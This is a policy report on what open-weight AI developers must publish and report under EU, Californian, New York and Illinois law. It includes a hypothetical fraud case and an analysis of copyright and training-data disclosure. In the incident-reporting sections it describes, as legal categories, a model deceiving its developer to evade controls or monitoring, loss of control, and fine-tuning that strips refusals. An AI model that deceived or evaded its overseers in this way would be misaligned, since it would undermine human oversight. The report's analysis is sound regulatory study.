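Much of the case for the exemption is that outsiders can examine open models themselves. A company building on an open model can download it, test it on its own data and inspect its internals, so it depends less on the developer's documentation than a customer of a closed service does. It also gets the public information on capabilities and limitations. Fairly little is therefore lost by exempting open developers from the second duty in Article 53(1).

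The exemption also encourages developers to allow commercial use. A developer who releases a mid-sized model under a licence that forbids commercial use has to produce the full documentation, but can avoid most of it by removing that restriction. More people may then study the model and build on it. The reduced paperwork matters most to a university group or a small company without a legal department.

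The technical documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, none of which is visible in the weights. The Act still requires the training-content summary because, as the Commission explains, open weights reveal little about the data. By the same reasoning, the Act should have kept the requirement to record tests. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclosed far more about their models than about the risks, and the exemption waives a duty to record some of the missing information.

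The loss is also worse for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer's work before release may be all that the AI Office can examine. An exempt developer has no duty under Article 53 to document that work. A developer outside the EU with no representative there is also harder to question.

The lost documentation may have been of limited use, because it would have gone to the AI Office on request, not to the public, and the office may lack the staff to read it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if nobody read the documentation, requiring developers to describe their tests could still lead some to run them. Several of the developers whom Tang and colleagues interviewed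 wrote vague warnings because they had never measured the risks.

The burden on small teams is real, but the training-content summaries suggest that they can cope with some paperwork. Blankvoort and colleagues found that small groups of researchers and open-source developers had published their summaries while much richer companies had not. Technical documentation probably takes more work, especially for a team that has to run the tests first.

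On balance, the exemption removes one duty too many. The Act could still reward openness and close most of the gap by requiring developers to publish their test methods and results, along with the weights and the information on use, to qualify for the exemption. A developer that had tested its model could do this in a few pages of the model card, while one that had run no tests would have to say so or write the full documentation.

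## What must open developers publish in the United States and China?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. Unlike the EU AI Act, these laws give developers above their thresholds the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. The largest developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, whereas the EU's technical documentation goes only to the AI Office, and only on request. But most open models fall below the state thresholds.

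### Who has duties under SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Some descriptions of it are out of date because legislators weakened the bill before it passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law, contains the weaker terms.

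A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

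California's compute threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so its developer would have the full set of duties in the EU and none in California.

Publishing weights clearly counts as deploying a model, since the law defines deploying as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". People who fine-tune a downloaded model are very unlikely to become frontier developers, because the definition of a frontier developer is based on the compute that the person has used or intends to use.

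A company can also be a frontier developer because of a closed model and not have to publish a report on a smaller open model. This could matter for distillation. The law doesn't mention distillation, although it does count the compute a developer spends on modifying an earlier model.

### What the framework and the transparency report contain

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
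|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No | Yes, and review it every year |
| Publish a basic transparency report | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes, normally every three months and in confidence |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
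| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and about following its own framework |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework describes how the developer handles ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, the measures it takes when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews all this before deploying a model. None of the ten deals specifically with open release. One covers the security of unreleased weights, which no longer matters for an open model once its weights are uploaded.

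The law sets no standard for the framework's content, but it requires a large developer to follow whatever it has written. This makes voluntary promises enforceable and also rewards cautious wording. A company that promises to test every open model under hostile fine-tuning breaks the law if it skips the test, while a promise of "appropriate evaluation" is hard to break. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

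The basic transparency report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The report does not have to mention risk. A model card can serve as the report, but the law requires publication on the developer's own website, so a card that exists only on Hugging Face may not be enough. SB 53 does not require either tier to disclose training data. California covers that disclosure in a separate law, AB 2013.

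A developer may publish the report with the model, so an open release can become irreversible before anyone outside the company has seen the risk summary.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law does not address bias or unreliability.

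An exception covers information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can't use this exception by pointing to an earlier open model that gives the same answer, so small increases in capability don't automatically raise the baseline, as they do when a release is compared with the best existing model. However, the developer still chooses its own capability thresholds and could use that comparison to set them.

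The ban on misleading statements might also cover selective reporting. If a developer knew how an altered copy of its model performed but gave only the refusal rate of the released weights in its risk summary, the summary would be hard to defend as fair. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and no provision expressly requires developers to test altered weights.

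### Redactions and penalties

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could publish worst-case test results without the method used to produce them. The trade secret exception is easier to abuse than the safety and security ones, because training methods and data are commercially valuable to almost every developer.

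Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only against a large frontier developer. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is about €15 million. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no report also breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for it.

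### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) listing in the state's legal code. An outdated version of this act also exists. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the final amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and reduced the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

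The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's publication duties. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects, which may make a vague framework harder to defend. They must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office.

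New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which would seem to cover an open model that a Manhattan hospital downloads and runs. The law also preserves large developers' right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. Developers of open models will usually be able to point to someone else, such as whoever removed the safeguards.

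Illinois has the most demanding law, SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must publish a framework from 1 January 2028 and hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

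The auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it described and followed its own rules when it decided to release, which an outsider with only the weights cannot do. The auditor certifies compliance with the law's publication and framework duties, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. An annual audit may also come months after the weights were released, when it is mainly useful for the next release.

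The engrossed draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would penalize only large developers, with the same maximums as New York: $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

By the start of December 2026, no US federal statute had set publication requirements for open developers. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

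Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the Trump administration's other attempts to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the Commission has no such power. An executive order does not repeal a state law, and Colorado replaced its AI Act before the suits against it produced a ruling.

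The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, could change much more. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which these three laws cover. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the bill a minimum standard instead, so that more protective state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. It is too early to tell which version will prevail.

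### Four kinds of open developer

| Developer | Duties for an open model above 10^26 operations | What is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Large US company | Framework, full transparency report and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois from 2028 | Which of its open models exceed the threshold |
| US start-up with revenue below $500 million | Basic transparency report and incident reports | Its training compute, and whether it has affiliates whose revenue counts |
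| Chinese laboratory | The same as an American developer of its size | Compute, revenue, and whether a state could enforce the law |
| University | Possibly those of a large developer in California; an exemption for academic research at New York colleges | Whether its income counts as revenue, and whether a public university is covered |

Meta and Nvidia are far above the revenue threshold, so their obligations for a model depend on how much compute they used to train it. They know that figure but don't have to include it in the transparency report. If a company publishes an open model without a report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company has broken the law or the model is too small to be covered. California has partly recognised this problem. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, taking into account whether outsiders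 can verify who is covered.

Open weights help a little with that. The files reveal the number of parameters, and the rough formula for training compute then gives the number of tokens needed to cross the line. For an ordinary model with 405 billion parameters:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 41 trillion tokens

A smaller model would need proportionately more text, and below some size the amount becomes implausible. But the developer may not disclose how much text it used, and the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, though the weights don't show how much of either went into training.

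A start-up could spend investors' money on a very large training run long before it earns $500 million. It would have to publish only the basic report, which could lawfully leave out any discussion of risk. Thinking Machines Lab's card for Inkling has gaps but contains much more than the basic report requires. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up that earned $100 million last year and $800 million this year becomes a large developer only next January.

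SB 53 makes no exception based on where a developer trains its models, and New York's law depends on whether the model operates in the state. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights for anyone to download would therefore find it hard to stay outside the laws' formal scope. Alibaba clearly meets the size threshold, but a private laboratory might not disclose its income or its affiliates' income. Even if an attorney general could establish the facts, collecting a penalty from a company with no offices or assets in the United States would be difficult. The state laws probably matter more to Chinese companies that sell cloud services in the United States.

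A university is unlikely to reach 10^26 operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24, one-sixteenth of the threshold. A university that reached the threshold might fall in the upper tier, because a large research university can take in well over $500 million a year and SB 53 doesn't state whether tuition and grants count as revenue. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state, but not at colleges elsewhere. New York and Illinois also define a "person" in terms of nongovernmental organisations, which may leave out public universities. In Illinois, making a model available primarily for research on it is not deployment, and a university could try to argue that this covers weights released under a research-only licence.

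### The White House accord

Meta and Nvidia also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no one can enforce it in court.

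An auditor who examined internal controls before a release could be useful for an open developer. Unlike Illinois's law, however, the accord creates no legal duty to publish the findings and sets no penalty for refusing the audit. A company that breaks its word mainly risks embarrassment, and only if someone outside the company finds out.

### What binds a developer in China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The 2024 and 2025 editions were guidance from a national standards committee, and the first warned that flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it. Such guidance can influence later rules and what officials expect of companies, but unless version 3.0 is more than guidance, a laboratory doesn't break the law just by ignoring it.

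Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed a set of AI safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised safety testing and greater transparency, again with no legal penalty for breaking these promises. A few months later, Alibaba released Qwen 3, which scored zero in the risks category of the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

China's binding rules apply mainly to services. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in China must disclose the service's intended users and uses. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to the authorities when they inspect it. The measures exclude organisations that develop such technology without offering a service to the Chinese public. DeepSeek and Alibaba are covered as providers of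 public chatbots, but a laboratory that only uploads model weights can argue that it offers no service. If that argument holds, the laboratory may have to publish more under the EU AI Act than under Chinese law.

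## How does incident reporting work when the developer cannot see the model in use?

A developer can write a model card or a risk summary before it uploads the weights, but most incidents happen afterwards. Laws on incident reporting require developers to tell the authorities when their models are involved in serious harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look up what users asked and how the model answered, but the developer of an open model usually has to wait for a journalist, a researcher or the police to tell it about an incident.

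### The EU's deadlines

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*, paragraph 1(c)). The Act does not set a number of days, but developers that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines in its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

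| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting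 template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

The Act's definition of a serious incident does not fit open models well. As quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, it covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. A file of weights is a model, and it becomes part of a system only when someone builds software around it. For an open model, that is usually someone the developer does not know. The Code avoids this problem because its test is whether the model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, no matter who built the system.

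The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers the reporting duty for high-risk systems in Article 73 and expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose models. Developers of open models therefore have little official help with the borderline cases below.

### Four kinds of incident in California and New York

California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident". In AGORA's copy of the law, it has four kinds:

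1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

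A frontier developer must report any of these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the fourth kind can occur without anyone suffering harm. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. If someone steals unreleased weights but has not yet hurt anyone with them, the theft is therefore reportable under the EU's Code but not under California's first category.

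New York's RAISE Act covers the same four kinds of incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. The 24-hour rule is the same as California's. IRMI, an American publisher on insurance and risk, describes the same deadlines in the version of the act that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

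### What is unauthorised access to public weights?

If anyone may download a model, downloading it is authorised. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 also authorises modifying it. If a person strips the safeguards from such a model and injures someone with the modified version, this is probably not the first kind of incident that California defines.

A restrictive licence might change that. If the licence forbade users to remove safeguards, removing them would arguably be an unauthorised modification, and a resulting injury would be reportable. A developer with a strict licence would then have more to report than one that allowed everything, which would give developers little incentive to write strict licences. A ban on harmful uses would probably not have this effect, because it restricts how people use the model, not whether they may alter it.

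The EU's Code is clearer. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as taking weights or associated assets from "their secure storage", so the definition excludes public weights. The Code's security duties for a model also end when the developer makes the model's weights available for download.

Some thefts and tampering still count as incidents after a release. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and kept it private, so anyone who took that copy would be stealing weights from secure storage. An attacker could also break into a developer's account on a hub and replace the model with a sabotaged version. That modification would be unauthorised, so if it injured someone it would probably fall within California's first category.

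The other Californian categories depend on whose control the model escapes and whom it deceives. The law does not define "loss of control". For an open model it must mean loss of the user's control, because otherwise every open release would qualify from the first download. The fourth category covers only deception of the developer, so a model that deceived a hospital running it would not qualify. After release, the developer of an open model is likely to see qualifying deception only in its own laboratory or on a service it hosts.

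The second category is the most likely to cover misuse of downloaded copies. It includes harm that the developer's release of the model materially contributed to. But the harm must meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### When has a developer discovered an incident?

SB 53 does not say what "discovering" an incident means. Suppose someone posts convincing evidence of an injury on a model's discussion page and nobody at the company reads it for two months. The developer could argue that the 15 days began only when an employee read the post, or even later, when its lawyers concluded that the event met the definition.

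New York's wording blocks the second argument, because the 72-hour deadline also runs from when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. It does not clearly block the first. Large developers in both states must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. But neither law sets a minimum level of monitoring, so a developer that watches carefully will find and have to report more incidents than one that does not.

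The Code deals with this problem by requiring signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for incidents. They must also tell users, people who modify the model, and companies that build on it where to report incidents. The Code's examples of monitoring include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. A developer can do all of these without seeing users' conversations with the model. The Code also gives the example of analysing logs of what users type and what the model answers, but a developer can do this only where it hosts the model itself.

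It is unclear when the search for incidents ends for an open model. The Code says monitoring after release lasts until the model's "retirement" from the market. A developer could take its files off the hub and claim that monitoring was over, although thousands of copies still worked. The commitment to report incidents is broader and covers "the entire model lifecycle", but the Code does not explain when that lifecycle ends for a model that nobody can delete.

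### Does the original developer have to report harm by a derivative?

In the EU, a developer's incident reporting duties probably extend to modified versions of its model. The Code covers incidents in which a model is indirectly involved, and it requires signatories to make it easy for "downstream modifiers" to report incidents to them. That requirement would make little sense if incidents involving modified models did not concern the original developer. The glossary also counts versions fine-tuned for different purposes, and those with few or no safeguards, as versions of the same model, though it does not specify whether this includes versions made by third parties.

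Usually, only the original developer has a duty to report incidents. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is very large. The reason, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is that the Commission wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. If the original developer did not have to report, nobody would be legally required to report harm caused by most derivatives.

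Still, at some point a derivative has too little to do with the original. If someone merges five models and the result causes harm, each of the five developers could attribute the harm to another's model. Anyone who changes a model enough to become the provider of a model with systemic risk must report incidents involving the new model, but the Code does not clearly release the first developer from reporting them too.

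The American laws require developers to report incidents "pertaining to" their own frontier models. A lightly fine-tuned copy retains nearly all the original training, so it can reasonably be called the same model, but a developer could argue that a copy altered by a stranger is no longer its own. No court has had to decide the question, and one is unlikely to soon because the thresholds for harm are high.

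### A fraud on private hardware

Suppose an American company called Birch publishes a model under the Apache 2.0 licence. It used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model and earns more than $500 million a year, so it has the full set of duties in the EU, California and New York. It has also signed the Code.

In April a hobbyist fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing requests, and uploads the new version to a hub. In May a gang in Spain downloads it, trains it further on recordings of bank employees and runs it on a server in a rented office. The model drafts messages to pensioners that appear to come from their bank, and suggests replies to the pensioners' questions. Gang members check each message before sending it. By the end of July they have taken €4 million from 600 people.

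Police seize the server on 1 August. On 6 August a newspaper reports that the server held a version of Birch's model, and a Birch employee reads the article that day.

| Who | What they could know | Must they report under these laws? |
|---|---|---|
| The gang | Everything | No |
| Victims and their banks | The messages and payments, but not which model wrote the messages | No |
| The hobbyist | That the model no longer refuses, and roughly how many people downloaded it | No, because the fine-tuning used too little compute |
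| The hub | Who downloaded the hobbyist's version, if it keeps such records | No |
| The police | Which files were on the server, and any saved conversations | No |
| Birch | Nothing before 6 August, then what the newspaper printed | Probably in the EU; not in California or New York |

The duty to report falls on Birch, which has almost no information, and not on the people with the best information. Even the police may find it hard to identify the model, because the gang's further training changed the hash and an expert would have to compare the weights directly.

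Birch's duty to report in the EU depends on whether €4 million stolen from 600 people is "serious harm to property". It probably is, but the Code gives no minimum amount. The Code requires a report when a developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm. Birch might argue that the gang could have written its messages with another model or without one, but the safer course is to report by 21 August, 15 days after the employee read the article.

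Birch would take most of its initial report from the newspaper. It could give approximate dates, the harm, the victims and the name of the model, and say what it planned to do. The later analysis of causes should describe the inputs the gang used, the model's outputs and how the gang got round the safeguards. Birch can't describe any of this unless the police share the server's contents. The Code allows for such gaps, since developers report "to the best of their knowledge" and must record what they do not yet know.

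The fraud is not a critical safety incident under California law, because nobody was injured and the loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. Even a billion-dollar loss might not qualify, because theft counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here people checked every message. New York uses the same definitions. Fraud of this kind is among the more likely ways for a downloaded model to hurt people, but neither state would require anyone to report it.

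Birch can't stop the gang from using any other copies it has, or return anyone's money. It can publish a warning that identifies the hobbyist's version by its hash, and ask the hub to remove that version, which would at least prevent new downloads. It can also use the hub's records of which models were derived from which to look for similar versions. A description of the messages would help banks more than information about the model, because banks can look for the same pattern in other customers' complaints.

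Birch should also update the model card, ideally stating how little training it took to remove the refusals and how well the altered model wrote fraudulent messages in Birch's tests. Under the Code, Birch must update the longer risk report it gave the AI Office if the incident materially undermines its reasons for considering the model acceptably safe. Other signatories with similar models may also have to update their reports because of the incident.

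The incident can most affect Birch's next release. Before publishing the new model, the company could repeat the hobbyist's and the gang's training on it and compare the results with those for the old model. It could also offer the new model only through its own service at first and watch how people misuse it. The Code lists such a delay in publishing the weights as a possible safety measure.

Birch can legally call the incident resolved well before the last copy disappears, because the Code requires it to repair the harm only "if possible", and to assess and reduce the systemic risks.

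### Reports that nobody has to make

Voluntary reports matter more for open models than for closed ones because outsiders are more likely to have the evidence. Outsiders can report through several channels, which suit different kinds of problems.

| Channel | What it is good for | Weakness for open models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A public record of harms that anyone can add to, subject to review by editors | Relies heavily on press reports, which often do not name the model |
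| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Comparing incidents across countries, using news coverage | The same |
| AI Office channels | Confidential information from whistleblowers, and complaints from companies that build on a model | Ordinary victims may not fit either group |
| California's portal | Confidential reports of critical safety incidents from the public | Few harms meet the definition |
| Discussion pages on a hub | Warning people who visit the page of a particular model | Does not reach people using copies from elsewhere |
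| Security advisories | Faults in particular versions of software, with instructions for fixing them | Many faults in a model have no fix for existing copies |

The European Commission says it aims to align the AI Act's incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible. That framework includes a common reporting format, so the international monitor and the EU's legal system may become easier to compare.

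Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites both developers and the public to report incidents through California's portal. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with models below its compute threshold, which include most open models.

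*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that researchers can submit before anyone is harmed, whereas an incident report can be filed only after something goes wrong. The reporter identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and explains whom it might affect. The paper also calls for legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and for a central body to pass reports to every company concerned, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's.

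This suits open models in one respect, since the recipient can repeat the reporter's test on exactly the same files. The shared form would also help with derivatives, because a central body could send a single report to the original developer, the hub and the companies that host modified versions.

The usual way of handling security flaws works less well for open models. Researchers normally tell the developer first and wait before publishing, so that the developer can fix the product and users can install the fix. With an open model, waiting gives hosting companies time to add filters and the developer time to prepare a new version, but people who keep the old files remain exposed however long the researcher waits. Signatories to the Code normally cannot delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days.

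### Why incident counts say little about open models

There seems to be no reliable public count of incidents caused by open models. A low number in a database would not show that open models are safe, because investigators can identify closed models more easily. The victim may have used a well-known chatbot and be able to name it, or the provider may have noticed the misuse in its logs. When a criminal runs a downloaded model at home, the only visible evidence may be its output, such as a fake photograph or a convincing letter.

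Suppose that open and closed models each contribute to 100 similar harms. If investigators identify the model in 60 of the closed cases and 10 of the open cases, a database of these incidents will make closed models look six times as harmful as open ones.

Flaw reports may have the opposite bias. Researchers can examine open weights without permission and publish exactly how they broke the safeguards, so they may report more flaws in open models even where closed models are no better. Well-known models will also attract more reports than obscure ones, regardless of how flawed they are. To compare risks, researchers would need to know both how many incidents each model causes and how much people use it, and nobody has usage figures for private copies.

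### What regulators have received so far

By late November 2026, neither the EU nor California appears to have published any incident report about an open model, or a count of such reports. The EU's best-known inquiries, the follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, concern closed models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, says the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Both companies were running the models themselves, so they had a far better chance of answering than Birch would.

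The AI Office may have received information about open models without the public knowing, because Article 55 requires it to treat what it receives as confidential. Reports to California are also exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to report, but it also prevents the reports from damaging their reputations, because a buyer choosing between two models can't find out which one has been involved in more incidents.

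California must produce annual incident reports from 1 January 2027, and New York from a year later. Both states will combine the figures and remove identifying details, so even with these reports, readers may not be able to tell whether any of the models was open.

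## Does the risk of copyright suits keep open developers from naming their training data?

Many developers of open models describe their training data only in general terms. A common explanation is that precise descriptions would invite copyright suits. If so, the threat of damages is weakening disclosure, a form of accountability that doesn't depend on damages.

To sue, a copyright owner must plausibly claim that the developer copied their work. This is easier if the developer's paper names a dataset whose contents are public, because authors can search it for their books. Otherwise they may have to rely on a leak or get the model to reproduce passages. A developer that fears large damages therefore has a reason to disclose less about its data, even if it believes its training was lawful.

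### What naming a source can cost

The US Copyright Act lets owners of registered works claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that infringed the copyright in 100,000 registered books would owe at least $75 million in most cases, and could owe as much as $15 billion.

In 2025 the closed developer Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. Statutory damages for the same books would have been about $360 million at the usual minimum and $72 billion at the maximum. Judge William Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, an American exception to copyright, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic's liability therefore came from how it had obtained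 the books, so a developer that named a pirated collection in its training data would give plaintiffs the fact they most need.

Meta named seven sources of training data for Llama 1 in its February 2023 paper and gave the share of training that each supplied. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) lists them: 67% from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 15% from C4 (a filtered version of that archive), 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% from scientific papers, and 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Some of the books came from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books inside a public dataset called the Pile. On 7 July 2023, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta, and their complaint relied on the paper's description of the book data.

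Eleven days after the suit, Meta released Llama 2, whose paper named no sources and mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Meta had probably written most of the paper before the suit, so the suit may not explain the omission. But Meta may already have expected to be sued, since other authors had sued OpenAI in June.

The suit itself produced better evidence of Meta's motives. In documents unsealed in early 2025, employees discussed using LibGen, an online library of pirated books, as a source of training data and proposed not mentioning it publicly. They were worried about regulators and the press as well as the courts. Fear of the consequences therefore played a part in one large open developer's decisions about disclosure.

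### Disclosure across 41 releases

Islam and Zaman's audit, finished in October 2026, shows how widespread this silence is. It examines 41 releases from 17 model families, using 24 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. All the indicators concern pretraining, the long first phase of training before a developer teaches a model to follow instructions. They cover where the data came from, how the developer processed it, what it contained and how much computing power the training took.

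The 27 releases that offered weights but little of the data or code scored 5.19 on average, and none scored above 10. The 14 that also gave outsiders what they need to reproduce the model averaged 16.07, and none scored below 14. Publishing data and code earns points and also puts a release in the second group, which explains part of the gap.

The audit compared successive releases in ten families.

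| Family | Scores out of 24, oldest release first |
|---|---|
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 (from LLM360) | 17, 15 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |

Across 24 pairs of consecutive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. An unchanged score can still include losses. OLMo 3 has the same total as OLMo 2, but it gained three points and lost three others.

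Of the 27 open-weight releases in the audit, only Llama 1 got the point for naming its largest public datasets. It is more than three years old, and authors sued its developer over one of the named datasets.

This pattern doesn't establish a cause. Islam and Zaman recorded what developers disclosed, not why, and they warn that a lost point does not show deliberate withholding. A developer may have used the same data as before and not bothered to say so. The researchers also assessed all the documents as they stood in 2026, so older models had had more time to accumulate documentation. Some of the comparisons are between quite different kinds of model. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, which both researchers then checked. Above all, the audit has no comparison group of similar developers that faced no risk of being sued.

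### Secrecy, contamination and effort

The strongest rival explanation is competition. A developer may keep quiet about its data because competitors could copy its methods. The kinds of information that disappeared support this. Across the 24 steps, developers lost 38 points and gained 28. Of the 38 lost points, 23 were for data processing (13) or computing power (10). Neither kind of information names a source for plaintiffs to search, so copyright can't easily explain why a developer would stop reporting, for example, how many processors it used.

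Llama fits the legal explanation better. Its score for data processing went from 3 to 0 and back to 3, while its score for acquiring data fell from 2 to 1 to 0. With Llama 3.1, Meta again explained how it had cleaned its data, even though rivals can use that information, but it did not name its sources, which would help a plaintiff.

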